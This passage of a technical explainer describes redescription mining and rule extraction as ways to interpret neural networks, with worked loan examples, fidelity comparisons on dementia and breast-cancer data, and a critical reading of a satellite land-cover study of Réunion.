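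Of the initial input queries, "income at most 36 and debt above 12" best matches high activity in neuron 1. Applicants 1, 2 and 3 satisfy both, and only applicant 6 satisfies one without the other, so J = 3/4.

CLUS-RM now turns the two neuron queries into targets for a new input tree. The targets are exact opposites, so we only need to follow one, high activity. Its sum for the whole table is 4 × 4/8 = 2. Splitting debt at 13 reduces the sum to 0.8, while the best income split reduces it to 1.33. The higher-debt group, applicants 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, is large enough to split again. Splitting it at an income of 60 separates applicant 7 from the rest.

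This table gives J for every input query from both trees:

| Tree | Input query | Support | J with neuron 1 above 0.5 (1, 2, 3, 6) | J with neuron 1 at most 0.5 (4, 5, 7, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Income at most 36 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Initial | Income above 36 | 6, 7, 8 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Initial | Income at most 36 and debt above 12 | 1, 2, 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0/7 = 0 |
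| Initial | Income at most 36 and debt at most 12 | 4, 5 | 0/6 = 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| New | Debt above 13 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| New | Debt at most 13 | 4, 5, 8 | 0/7 = 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| New | Debt above 13 and income at most 60 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4/4 = 1 | 0/8 = 0 |
| New | Debt above 13 and income above 60 | 7 | 0/5 = 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The alternation raised the best J from 0.75 to 1 by moving the income limit from 36 to 60, which brought in applicant 6. The poor initial guess about income did not hurt the final result, because the second input tree took its target from the neuron rather than from the first tree.

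CLUS-RM can also improve an inexact match by extending a query with "or". "Debt at most 13" covers three of the four applicants with low activity but misses applicant 7. Adding "or debt above 13 and income above 60" includes applicant 7 and raises J from 0.75 to 1. The longer query is the negation of the exact match already found.

Neither exact match would pass the p-value test. With supports of four out of eight, the binomial p-value is 0.11, and no match in a table of eight cases can have a p-value below 0.01.

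The run also missed an exact match. "Debt at most 16" and "neuron 1 between 0.1 and 0.7" are each true of applicants 3, 4, 5 and 8 and nobody else. The neuron tree split neuron 1 only once, so it could not represent a range with two limits. A deeper tree might have found this match, but each tree is still built by choosing the best test available at each step and keeping it.

### Adding a random forest

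A single tree gives a narrow range of queries, because the same strong attributes tend to be chosen for the early tests. *Redescription mining augmented with random forest of multi-target predictive clustering trees* (Mihelčić, Džeroski and colleagues, 2017) added a random forest, a collection of trees that consider only a random subset of attributes at each test. In the experiments, the forest had 50 trees, which predicted the same targets as the main tree. CLUS-RM used the forest's queries to form redescriptions and then discarded them, so only the main tree set the next targets.

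If the subset is too small, some attributes may never get a chance. A tree of depth d has up to q = 2^d − 1 tests. For an attribute to be available in at least one of them with probability P, each test should consider about

k = N(1 − (1 − P)^(1/q))

of the N attributes. For 50 neurons, trees of depth 3 and a probability of 90%, that comes to 14 neurons per test. When the formula gives a very small number, as it does for deep trees, Mihelčić and colleagues use log₂ N instead.

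More varied redescriptions were not always more accurate. On a table of 199 countries, the forest produced redescriptions that shared fewer attributes with one another, but it lowered the accuracy of the final set. The algorithm already found accurate matches with one tree, and its selection procedure replaced some of them with redescriptions of less familiar groups of countries.

The user chooses how many rounds CLUS-RM runs. Mihelčić and colleagues ran 120 rounds on the European mammal data and 800 on the smaller country table. Each round compares every query on one side with every query on the other, so 500 queries on each side require 250,000 comparisons. The results also depend on the initial shuffle, and a long run can produce thousands of redescriptions that the analyst still has to choose from.

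### More than two views

A network with several recorded layers gives more than two views, and comparing every combination of queries across them soon takes too much computation. With four views and 100 queries in each, there are 100⁴ = 100 million combinations. *Approaches For Multi-View Redescription Mining* (Mihelčić and Šmuc, 2020) instead starts by comparing queries between pairs of views. Four views form six pairs, so this step takes 6 × 100² = 60,000 comparisons.

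This first step is safe because adding a query never raises J. If the final redescription must have a J of at least 0.6, every pair of its queries must also have a J of at least 0.6, so the algorithm can drop all pairs below that threshold.

Each pair that passes is an incomplete redescription, and the algorithm turns it into a target for the remaining views. The target is 1 for cases where both queries are true and 0 for all others. The algorithm builds a predictive clustering tree on a third view to predict these targets, then tries to add a query from that tree to each pair. It keeps the result if J for all the queries stays above the minimum, and continues until the redescription has a query from every view.

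Of the eight applicants, "debt above 13 and income at most 60" and "neuron 1 above 0.5" both match exactly 1, 2, 3 and 6, so those four would be the target. Suppose a third view holds the predicted labels, and the network rejects applicants 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Adding "predicted label is reject" gives a redescription of three queries with J = 4/5 = 0.8, which would pass a minimum J of 0.6 but not 0.9.

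The pruning rule never removes a pair that could have led to a good result, but the search can still miss good redescriptions. A tree that predicts hundreds of overlapping targets usually fails on some of them, so Mihelčić and Šmuc also tested forests in which each tree predicts only a random subset. Memory is also limited, so when the store of candidates fills up, the algorithm discards incomplete redescriptions, starting with those that cover only two views.

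## Describing a classifier's predicted labels

When the output view contains a single yes/no column, such as "predicted label is reject" in the loan model, the only useful output queries are the label and its negation, so the trees don't need to alternate. The task reduces to ordinary rule learning, with the model's predictions in place of the true outcomes and the Jaccard index J as the score.

If the input view contains everything the model receives, some query always matches the predicted label exactly. A trained classifier gives identical inputs the same label, so an analyst could write out the inputs of every rejected applicant and join them with "or". This query would have a J of 1, but it would be as long as the list of rejections, so the difficulty is finding a short query that matches well.

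### Queries about the model's output

Redescription mining is more useful when there are several classes, because an output query can join them with "or". Suppose a network labels 40 patients "early impairment" and 50 "late impairment". A query on memory scores covers 36 of the first group, 45 of the second and 9 other patients. Its J is 36/94 = 0.38 with the early label and 45/95 = 0.47 with the late label, but 81/99 = 0.82 with "early or late". A rule learner that handles one class at a time could easily discard this query, although it describes the patients the network labels as impaired well.

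The output view can also contain the scores behind the labels. A label column treats an applicant with a rejection score of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99. With a score column, a query such as "rejection score between 0.4 and 0.6" selects the borderline applicants, and the search can look for what they have in common. Queries can also combine labels when a model assigns several to one case, such as "business and not technology" for a model that tags news articles by topic. Mihelčić and colleagues note that ExItNeRdoM handles such models without modification.

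If the diagnoses are added as a column, the query "predicted label is impaired and diagnosis is normal" covers the false alarms, and a matching query over the inputs describes the kinds of healthy people the network misclassifies. But an accurate model makes few mistakes, so these groups may fall below the minimum support.

### Surrogates and fidelity

An analyst can combine input queries for all the classes into a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the original. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) and *ERIC* (2020) both define its fidelity as accuracy measured against the network's predictions:

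fidelity = number of cases where the surrogate and the network give the same label / number of cases.

By this measure, the income-and-debt query from the loan example has a fidelity of 0.92, despite its J of 0.65. A surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats all the network's mistakes.

Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) divides the methods into two families. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs, while decompositional methods also work with its individual neurons. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes one early approach that turned rule extraction from a search problem into a learning problem. The network labels a set of cases, and a rule learner trains on those labels.

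Mihelčić and colleagues compared their redescriptions with extractors from both families:

- The pedagogical baseline uses C5.0, a standard program for learning decision trees and rules. It trains C5.0 on the original inputs, with the network's predictions as the target.
- DeepRED works backwards from the output. It builds a tree that predicts a class from the activations in the last hidden layer. The activation thresholds in this tree become targets for trees on the layer before, and so on back to the inputs. Substituting each layer's conditions into the next gives rules about the inputs.
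- REM-D follows the same layer-by-layer approach, with C5.0 as the learner. The comparison used a version of DeepRED that also relies on C5.0.
- ECLAIRE, introduced in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), handles each hidden layer separately. It learns rules that predict the network's label from one layer's activations, then finds input conditions that hold when those rules apply. This avoids a chain of substitutions through every layer, which can produce a huge number of rules in a deep network.

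All four produce rules about the inputs. The decompositional methods use hidden layers to find the rules, but applying the finished rules to a new patient doesn't require the network.

A surrogate can have perfect fidelity but be unreadable as a result. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method that converts a network into a full list of rules whose predictions always match the network's. A shortened list didn't match in every case, but on most datasets it had higher fidelity than an ordinary decision tree or TREPAN, an older extractor that builds trees. The first few rules accounted for most of the fidelity.

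### Queries over a knowledge base

The descriptions can use information other than the network's inputs. In *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers* (2021), Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues imitate an image classifier with queries over a knowledge base, a store of facts about objects and how they are related. They define an exact explanation as a query that returns exactly the cases the classifier assigns to a class, though they don't call their results redescriptions. They measure inexact explanations by precision, recall and J, which they call "degree".

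Their queries join conditions with "and" and can't use "or" or "not". But a query can refer to separate objects in an image, such as "contains a large gray cube and a large cylinder". A table with columns for "contains a cube" and "contains something gray" can't show whether the cube is gray, because the gray object might be a sphere. An analyst would have to add a column for gray cubes in advance.

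The search starts with one query per image in the class, containing everything recorded about that image. It repeatedly replaces the two most similar queries with the most specific query that covers both, unless the new query involves too many objects. Each combined query is a candidate explanation.

Liartis and colleagues tested this on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of artificial images of geometric objects with deliberately misleading training data. An image belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube was always grey in the class 1 training images, but could be any colour in the test images. The network assigned 125 test images to class 1, including only 118 of the 750 that belonged there.

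The best query the search found for these 125 images required a large gray cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object. It covered 83 images, all of which the network had assigned to class 1, so J was 0.66. The researchers then edited the query by hand:

| Query | Images covered | Of these, assigned to class 1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gray cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 83 | 83 | 0.66 |
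| Large cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 655 | 108 | 0.16 |
| Large gray cube, large cylinder | 93 | 93 | 0.74 |

Without "gray", the query covered hundreds of images that the network had assigned to other classes. Removing the metal object instead gave a shorter, better-matching query that the search had missed.

For class 3, the best match was the class's true definition, a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere. This query covered 750 images, and the network assigned 748 of them to class 3. The two exceptions each contained a large gray cube, the misleading feature from class 1. The network also assigned 130 images from the other two classes to class 3, and the query covered none of them. The query's J of 0.85 is high because the network usually gets class 3 right. An analyst interested in the network's mistakes would need a separate query for the 130 images.

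*Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, a longer journal article by Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, gives a medical example. A classifier predicts from recordings of coughs whether a person should see a doctor. An explanation in terms of the audio signal would mean little to a physician, but clinicians can label the recordings with terms such as "dry cough" and "sore throat" that the queries can then include. This works for the same reason as the pattern columns in the land-cover studies. It also has the same limitation, because the classifier never receives the clinicians' labels.

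### Selecting redescriptions that imitate a network

To build a surrogate from ExItNeRdoM's output, Mihelčić and colleagues use their Algorithm 3 to select a small set of redescriptions for each class.

It first discards every redescription whose precision is below a threshold δ. Precision here is the share of the redescription's support that the network assigns to the class in question. Each remaining redescription R receives a score:

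score(R) = (newly covered cases / cases still uncovered + J(R) + 2 × precision(R)) / 4.

J(R) measures how well R's own queries match one another. The double weight on precision favours redescriptions that rarely include cases from other classes. The algorithm adds the redescription with the highest score, updates the uncovered cases, and continues until the set covers all the cases that the network assigns to the class. (The printed pseudocode leaves parts of this loop unclear, so this account follows the authors' description in the text.)

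Suppose the loan network rejects 200 applicants and the search has found three redescriptions of them, with these invented values:

| Redescription | Support | Rejected applicants in support | Precision | J | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 130 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.83 | chosen |
| B | 180 | 150 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| C | 308 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

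The algorithm chooses A first because it has perfect precision. That leaves 70 rejected applicants uncovered. B includes everyone in A and adds only 20 of the 70, so its score falls. C covers all 70 and keeps its score, so the algorithm adds it, which also brings in the 108 accepted applicants in C's support. With δ = 0.9, only A would have been eligible, and the 70 applicants would have stayed uncovered. The threshold controls whether the surrogate covers difficult cases imprecisely or leaves them out.

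Once every case is covered, the algorithm replaces a chosen redescription with another that has the same support, a higher J and at least the same precision, if one exists. This can improve the match between the queries but does not change which cases the set covers.

Mihelčić and colleagues run the same procedure on rules, the individual queries from which they build redescriptions. A rule has no second query to compare it with, so they omit J from its score and divide by 3.

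### The fidelity tests

The comparison used two medical datasets. One comes from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study that collects cognitive tests, brain scans and genetic data. The networks trained on it had 33 inputs and sorted people into five classes: cognitively normal, memory concern, early mild cognitive impairment, late mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. The other is the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, which has 30 measurements of cell nuclei from each tumour. The networks trained on it had a single output neuron because each tumour is either benign or malignant.

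Mihelčić and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the cases into five parts and trains five networks, each with a different part held out for testing. They set δ to the highest value that left enough redescriptions to cover the training cases, which was 0.9 for breast cancer and 0.5 for dementia. At 0.5, up to half the cases covered by a redescription could have a different predicted label.

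The table shows the average fidelity and its spread across the folds. REM-T, a companion to REM-D, takes its rules from tree-based models.

| Method | Dementia | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAIRE | 0.559 ± 0.063 | 0.896 ± 0.030 |
| REM-D | 0.451 ± 0.036 | 0.898 ± 0.021 |
| DeepRED with C5.0 | 0.448 ± 0.029 | 0.898 ± 0.021 |
| C5.0 on inputs and predictions | 0.440 ± 0.082 | 0.896 ± 0.033 |
| REM-T | 0.362 ± 0.068 | 0.868 ± 0.032 |
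| ExItNeRdoM rules | 0.464 ± 0.072 | 0.877 ± 0.040 |
| ExItNeRdoM rules, with predicted label as a view | not reported | 0.879 ± 0.030 |
| ExItNeRdoM redescriptions | 0.431 ± 0.091 | 0.967 ± 0.010 |
| ExItNeRdoM redescriptions, without first-layer queries | 0.481 ± 0.093 | not reported |
| ExItNeRdoM redescriptions, with predicted label as a view | not reported | 0.977 ± 0.010 |

On the dementia data, ECLAIRE had the highest average. The best redescriptions came second once the researchers removed the queries about the first hidden layer. They found no statistically significant differences between the methods.

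None of these surrogates imitates the dementia networks well. The networks' predictions matched the recorded diagnoses for about 67% of people, averaged over the five folds. If the fidelity score is plain agreement, as in the usual definition, then a person's diagnosis predicts the network's output better than any surrogate in the table does. For breast cancer, the networks' predictions matched the diagnoses about 90% of the time, which is roughly the fidelity of ECLAIRE, REM-D, DeepRED and the C5.0 baseline, and only the redescriptions score clearly higher.

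### When the output layer is one of the views

The redescriptions achieved their seemingly impressive breast cancer result with access to information that the rival surrogates don't use. Their views included the original data, both hidden layers and the output layer. A network with one output neuron normally labels a tumour malignant if the output score is above 0.5 and benign otherwise, so a query such as "output score above 0.5" covers exactly the tumours that the network labels malignant.

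An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a network labels 200 of 500 tumours malignant, and an input query covers 240 tumours, including 180 of those 200. As a surrogate, the query makes 60 false alarms and misses 20 tumours, so its fidelity is 420/500 = 0.84. If a redescription joins it to "output score above 0.5" and a tumour counts as malignant only when both queries are true, the 60 false alarms disappear. Precision rises from 0.75 to 1 and fidelity to 480/500 = 0.96, although the input query has not changed. The redescription would also pass the precision threshold of 0.9, while the input query alone would fail it.

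Fidelity was still 0.967 without the predicted-label view, but that run kept the output neuron, which carries the same information. Mihelčić and colleagues cite this result to argue that redescriptions can describe predictions well "even without knowledge on predicted targets". Adding the label column back raised fidelity by only 0.01, as we would expect if the output neuron had already supplied most of the label information.

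Whether this explains the result depends on how they calculated fidelity, and they don't describe how they turn a redescription into a prediction. A case might have to satisfy all of the redescription's queries, or only the input query. They also don't explain what happens to a case that satisfies redescriptions of both classes, or of neither.

A case probably had to satisfy every query, including any query about the output layer. In the dementia results, removing the first-layer queries raised fidelity from 0.431 to 0.481. If only the input queries had counted, this should have made no difference, unless the researchers also repeated the selection and ended up with a different set.

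The dementia views also included the output layer, yet fidelity stayed low. This may be because the predicted label is the class with the highest of five scores, and a range for one or two scores often isn't enough to determine which is highest. For example, an Alzheimer's score of 0.3 may be the highest for one person and the second highest for another.

Mihelčić and colleagues suggest that the redescriptions did well because their queries can combine "and", "or" and "not". This may have helped, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the richer query language from that of the output neuron. A fair comparison would score the input queries alone, on the same held-out tumours as the other surrogates. If they still reached 0.97, they would be far better than anything else in the table. The closest available figures are the fidelities of the individual rules, 0.877 and 0.879, which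 are slightly below the C5.0 baseline.

It is also unclear which cases the search used. Mihelčić and colleagues report about 560 breast cancer cases when they describe the data for each fold, but the full dataset has 569, and four of the five parts would contain about 455. They may have given the approximate size of the whole dataset. If they instead mined redescriptions from nearly all the tumours, the scores would not show how well the redescriptions work on new tumours.

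### The printed dementia queries

Mihelčić and colleagues print one redescription for each of four dementia classes, all from the first fold. They print none for memory concern, which they attribute to the small number of people in that class. Each redescription has four queries, one for the original data and one for each of the network's three layers. They do not report the support, precision or J of these examples.

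The input values are on a rescaled range, which makes them harder to interpret:

| Predicted class | Query on the original data | Query on the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | ADAS13 from −3.3 to −0.6, APOE4 from 0.29 to 4.88, and midtemp from −2.5 to 2.5 | Not: Alzheimer's score from 0 to 0.09 |
| Late impairment | APOE4 from −0.58 to 4.88 | Not: normal score from 0.16 to 0.99 and early-impairment score from 0 to 0.11 |
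| Early impairment | Not: ADAS13 from −3.3 to −1.76 and ecog from 0 to 3.1 | Alzheimer's score from 0 to 0.11 |
| Normal | APOE4 from −0.86 to 0.29 | Normal score from 0 to 0.99 |

ADAS13 is a cognitive test on which a higher score normally means worse performance, so the Alzheimer's query appears to select people who did well. The researchers probably reversed the scale when they prepared the data, but they don't mention it. The query also sets a range for midtemp, a measure of part of the brain's temporal lobe. If the rescaling gave that column a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the range would include nearly everyone, so the condition would add very little.

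The input query for late impairment uses only APOE4, which records how many copies of a gene variant a person carries. The variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but many carriers stay healthy and many patients don't carry it. People have zero, one or two copies, so the query probably means "at least one copy". The query for normal cognition also uses only APOE4, and probably means "no copies". On their own, these two queries would suggest that the network distinguishes normal cognition from late impairment using a single gene, even though its 33 inputs include tests of memory and thinking.

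Everyone who satisfies the input query for Alzheimer's disease also satisfies the one for late impairment, because the first query's APOE4 range lies entirely within the second's. The input queries therefore cannot separate these two classes without a rule for which query takes priority.

The output queries are not very restrictive. The query for late impairment does not use the late-impairment score. The query for normal cognition accepts any normal score up to 0.99, so it includes people with normal scores near zero, whom the network classifies as impaired, and excludes only those with the highest normal scores.

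Much of the separation between classes must therefore come from the hidden-layer queries, some of which are very long. The first-layer query for Alzheimer's disease contains 24 activation ranges in four alternatives. A clinician could read the gene condition quickly, but it describes the network's predictions only in combination with conditions on neurons that have no medical meaning.

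## A land-cover classifier described by patterns in satellite images

The conditions on hidden neurons in the dementia study were not interpretable to a clinician. In their land-cover study, Méger and colleagues paired each such condition with a readable pattern in a year of satellite images of Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean.

### The images and the network

The data are 21 images that the European Sentinel-2 satellites took between January and December 2017. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres. The images contain about 39 million pixels, of which 880,828 are labelled with one of 11 land-cover classes. The labels come from a reference database that Dupuy, Gaetano and Le Mézo (2019) describe in *Mapping land cover on Reunion Island in 2017 using satellite imagery*. The classes are very uneven in size. Wooded areas make up 23% of the labelled pixels, while greenhouse crops make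 up only about 0.2% (1,931 pixels).

Every image has six channels. Four record brightness in blue, green, red and near-infrared light, which healthy plants reflect strongly. The other two are standard indexes calculated from these, one for vegetation (NDVI) and one for water (NDWI):

NDVI = (near infrared − red) / (near infrared + red)

NDWI = (green − near infrared) / (green + near infrared)

For each pixel, the network receives the values of that pixel and its eight neighbours on all 21 dates. It first processes the six channels separately, using three convolutions in each. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at successive dates. The first combines seven consecutive images, and the second and third each combine seven consecutive outputs of the previous convolution. A neuron after the third convolution therefore depends on 19 consecutive images. A window of 19 fits into 21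 images at three positions, and the network computes 32 values at each, which gives 96 neurons per channel. Méger and colleagues mined the activations of these neurons. Two further layers combine all six channels and output a score for each class.

The researchers kept the number of neurons small to make the network easier to interpret. It labelled 84.4% of the test pixels correctly, compared with 90.4% for a random forest and 91.3% for TempCNN, another convolutional network. *Channel-Based Attention for LCC Using Sentinel-2 Time Series* (Courteille, Benoit and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most accurate of the three comparison models, an earlier network by the same group that reached 92.2%. The redescriptions therefore explain a network that was designed partly for interpretability and was less accurate than the alternatives.

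Méger and colleagues used all the labelled pixels for the mining, including the 60% that had trained the network. They report an overall accuracy of 87% on this full set. But their precision and recall for each class are identical to those that Courteille and colleagues reported for the earlier network on its test pixels. Weighted by class size, these recalls imply an accuracy of 92.2%, not 87%, so the table almost certainly belongs to the earlier network.

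### What the attention weights measure

The network also calculates an attention weight for each channel, a number between 0 and 1 meant to show how much that channel contributed to a decision. Courteille and colleagues give the formula. If hᵢ is the list of activations for channel i, its weight is

αᵢ = sigmoid(⟨u, tanh(W hᵢ + b)⟩).

The network learns W, b and u during training. W and b turn the activations into a new list of numbers, and tanh maps each one to between −1 and 1. Multiplying these by the entries of u and adding the results gives a single number, which the sigmoid function converts to a weight between 0 and 1. The six weights don't have to add up to 1, so a pixel can have a high weight for every channel.

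These weights feed an auxiliary classifier, which receives the weighted sum of the six lists, Σ αᵢhᵢ, and learns to predict the same labels. The main classifier, whose labels count as the network's decisions, receives the activations without the weights. A high weight shows that a channel mattered for the auxiliary classifier's predictions, but the main classifier could use the neurons they share differently. Courteille and colleagues also tried passing the weighted activations directly to a single classifier, which made the weights part of the decision. That version was 89.7% accurate, compared with 91.1% for the same design with an auxiliary classifier.

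Even if we take the weights at face value, they only show which channels mattered. The near-infrared channel had a very high weight for pasture, but that doesn't show whether the network relied on a constant level, a seasonal drop or something else. Méger and colleagues used redescriptions to add this detail.

### Turning a year of images into yes/no columns

To build the pattern columns, the researchers divided each channel's pixel values into three equally filled bins (low, medium and high). "High" means roughly the top third of that channel's values and has no fixed physical meaning. Each pixel becomes a series of 21 symbols, one per image.

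The symbols of a pattern must occur in order, but other symbols may come between them. For example, the series medium, low, high, medium contains the pattern "medium → high → medium". The dates don't matter, so two pixels can have the same pattern at different times of year.

An enormous number of sequences occur somewhere on the island. To find the ones worth keeping, the group used a method from Julea, Méger and colleagues, in *Extraction of Frequent Grouped Sequential Patterns from Satellite Image Time Series*, which sets two conditions. A pattern must cover a minimum area, and the pixels it covers must be close together. The measure of closeness is the average connectivity:

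AC = total number of covered neighbours, summed over all covered pixels / number of covered pixels.

Each pixel has eight neighbours, so a pixel in the middle of a solid block contributes 8 and an isolated pixel contributes 0. A long line one pixel wide averages about 2. For Réunion, the minimum average was 5, which favours compact areas such as fields. Unlabelled neighbours counted as not covered. The minimum area was 881 pixels, or 0.1% of the labelled ones, low enough to allow a pattern shared by about half the greenhouse pixels.

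The researchers then dropped every pattern contained in a longer qualifying pattern. They ranked the rest by how likely each was to appear in randomized copies of the data, and kept the 20 most likely and the 20 least likely in each channel. This gave every pixel 40 yes/no columns per channel, or 240 in total.

Such a pattern can identify a type of land well. Julea and colleagues tested the method on farmland near Bucharest, using 20 images of the vegetation index taken between October 2000 and July 2001. One pattern had a medium value, then ten high values, then four low ones, as we might expect from a crop that grows and then ripens. It covered 61.4% of the wheat pixels, and 96.3% of the labelled pixels it covered were wheat. If the other query is wheat, J is 0.60.

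### Searching within each predicted class

Méger and colleagues searched for redescriptions in four predicted classes: pasture, rocks, water and urban area. For each class, they took only the pixels that the network had assigned to it and ran ReReMi once per channel, making 24 searches. A near-infrared neuron could therefore match only a near-infrared pattern.

A neuron query could join ranges for up to four neurons with "and", while the other query was always a single pattern. The researchers switched off "or" and "not" to keep the results simple. Both queries had to be true for at least 5% of the class's pixels, and the p-value had to be at most 0.05. The researchers set the minimum J at only 0.01, the software's default, because they wanted as many redescriptions as possible. They then removed a redescription if its pixels already supported others with a higher J.

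The 24 searches produced 53 redescriptions:

| Predicted class | Redescriptions | Range of J | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 15 | 0.15–0.47 | 91% |
| Rocks | 18 | 0.08–0.41 | 72% |
| Water | 8 | 0.17–0.66 | 73% |
| Urban area | 12 | 0.08–0.48 | 65% |

Only two of the 53 redescriptions have a J above 0.5, and both are for water. The last column gives the share of pixels that satisfy both sides of at least one redescription. Méger and colleagues describe the classifier's decisions for these pixels as explained, which is generous because many of the matches are loose. A pixel counts as covered even if its only redescription has a J of 0.08, and adding redescriptions can raise the share but never lower it.

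No channel covered more than 70% of any class's decisions. A pasture decision most often satisfied two redescriptions, from different channels, and some decisions satisfied as many as eight. Decisions in the other three classes most often satisfied one redescription.

### Pasture

Near infrared had the highest attention weight for pasture, and the search found two redescriptions in that channel. The first pairs "neuron 10 above 3.35" with a pattern of 20 high values in a row. The series has 21 images, so the pattern describes land that stayed green almost all year. Both conditions hold for 40% of the pasture decisions, with a J of 0.42.

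The second combines three neurons:

- neuron 33 between −35.4 and −5.0
- neuron 62 between −7.6 and −1.2
- neuron 70 between 0.3 and 1.4

(The paper prints the lower limit for neuron 62 as positive, but a minus sign is probably missing, because the range would otherwise be impossible.) The matching pattern is four high values followed by five medium ones, which Méger and colleagues interpret as a loss of plant matter. This redescription covers 8% of the decisions, with a J of 0.19.

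No pixel can have both patterns, because 20 high values leave room for only one other symbol. Together, the two redescriptions cover 48% of the pasture decisions. The researchers mapped them over the Plaine des Cafres, an inland area of pasture. The maps colour pixels by whether they satisfy both queries, only the neuron query, only the pattern or neither, and show the date on which the pattern ended. The drop from high to medium ended on different dates in different places, especially in the north of the plain.

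Neuron 10 cannot be detecting the whole first pattern, because it depends on at most 19 images and the pattern requires high values in 20. It could respond to high near-infrared values over most of the year, or to something that usually accompanies them. The network also receives exact values rather than values sorted into three bins, so it need not use the boundary between "medium" and "high" at all.

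The vegetation index had a low attention weight for pasture and produced only one weak redescription, with a J of 0.15 and a support of 5%. Méger and colleagues took this to confirm that the index was of little use for detecting pasture in these images. But Courteille and colleagues found that their earlier network used the index for pasture on the same images. The finding therefore applies to one network, and a different design trained on the same data can rely on different channels.

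### Water

The only redescription of water in the water index has the highest J in the study, 0.66. It pairs "neuron 92 between −31.6 and −2.5" with the pattern low → low → medium → low → low → low → low. Both hold for 60% of the water decisions.

The low values are surprising because water reflects very little near-infrared light, so its index should be high by the printed formula. The group may have calculated the index with the opposite sign. Courteille and colleagues report that the index correlates, apparently positively, with near infrared and the vegetation index, whereas the printed formula should give a negative correlation. The network could learn equally well from either version, but a reader who took "low" literally would misunderstand the pattern.

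A map of this pattern showed that it mainly covered the sea. The experts who labelled the data had marked eight large blocks of coastal water, and the pattern covered these. It missed the inland water in the nature reserve at the Étang de Saint-Paul, a pond surrounded by vegetation, although the network correctly labelled it as water. The patterns matched in the blue, green and red channels also described only the sea. Near infrared and the vegetation index produced no redescriptions of water.

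To find out whether the missing patterns existed, the researchers checked the 40 near-infrared patterns by hand. Seven suited inland water, including one with three high values followed by six medium ones. They then lowered the minimum support from 5% to 1% of the water decisions and repeated the search, which found five near-infrared redescriptions. Two of these used patterns from the seven identified by hand.

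There were too few inland pixels to pass the first threshold. An analyst who stopped at 5% might have concluded that the network didn't use near infrared for water, and might have made the same kind of mistake with any other small group within a class. Méger and colleagues found the gap only because they knew the pond was there.

The channels with high attention weights sometimes differed from those with good redescriptions. For water, the water index had the lowest attention weight of the six channels but the best redescription. The vegetation index had a higher weight than near infrared, but no redescriptions of inland water were found for the vegetation index. For rocks, the attention weights were higher for visible and near-infrared light, but redescriptions in the water index covered more decisions than those in any other channel. The two methods measure different things, so these differences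 don't show that either is wrong, but they make it harder to use one to confirm the other.

### How much of the overlap is chance

Both of the most prominent matches are close to what unrelated queries would produce, which can be checked from the published figures. If S is the share of a class's decisions that satisfy both queries and J is the Jaccard index, the share that satisfy at least one is S/J. If the two queries separately cover shares a and b, then a + b = S + S/J. The overlap expected by chance, a × b, is smallest when one query's support lies inside the other's and largest when both supports are the same size.

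| Redescription | J | Decisions satisfying both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture, near infrared, 20 high values | 0.42 | 40% | 38–46% |
| Pasture, near infrared, high then medium | 0.19 | 8% | 3–6% |
| Water, water index | 0.66 | 60% | 55–57% |
| Urban area, blue | 0.48 | 15% | 5% |

For the best water match, the overlap is a few percentage points above the chance level. The pasture match based on neuron 10 is weaker still. The search kept only overlaps that were larger than expected, so the expected overlap must be below 40%. That is possible only if one of the two queries is true of roughly 90% or more of the pasture decisions. It is probably the neuron query, because a threshold with no upper limit is easier to meet than a query that requires 20 high values. If so, neuron 10 is above 3.35 for nearly every pixel labelled as pasture, whether or not the pixel has the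 pattern.

The classifier labels tens of thousands of pixels "pasture", so even a very small excess over chance gives a p-value below 0.05. The second pasture match has a much lower J, 0.19, but its overlap exceeds chance by a larger factor. The urban match is the most convincing of the four, with about three times the overlap expected by chance.

### Describing a class without separating it from others

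A redescription found only among pasture decisions shows what some of those pixels have in common, but not whether other land shares that property. The search didn't compare pasture with forest or sugar cane, which may also stay green all year, and neuron 10 may be just as active for them.

In the near-infrared results, a pixel can match the patterns of two classes. The second pasture pattern has four high values followed by five medium ones, and the inland water pattern has three high values followed by six medium ones, so a pixel with four high values and then six medium ones matches both. Méger and colleagues' map of the inland water pattern also shows it on vegetated land around the pond. In blue, green and red light, the patterns for both rocks and urban areas are mostly steady medium or high values. These patterns may describe each class accurately, but they would be poor guides to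 which label the network will choose.

The wheat pattern near Bucharest did distinguish its class, but Julea and colleagues could tell only because they counted the pixels with other labels that had the pattern. The same count would be easy on Réunion, since the network had already labelled every pixel in the table. One could instead mine all the classes together, with the predicted label as another view. Restricting the search to one class also hides relationships that hold across the island. For example, if neuron 10 is active and near infrared is high for most pasture pixels but few others, the two could be closely related overall but look almost unrelated within pasture.

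### The masking question and the 2024 article

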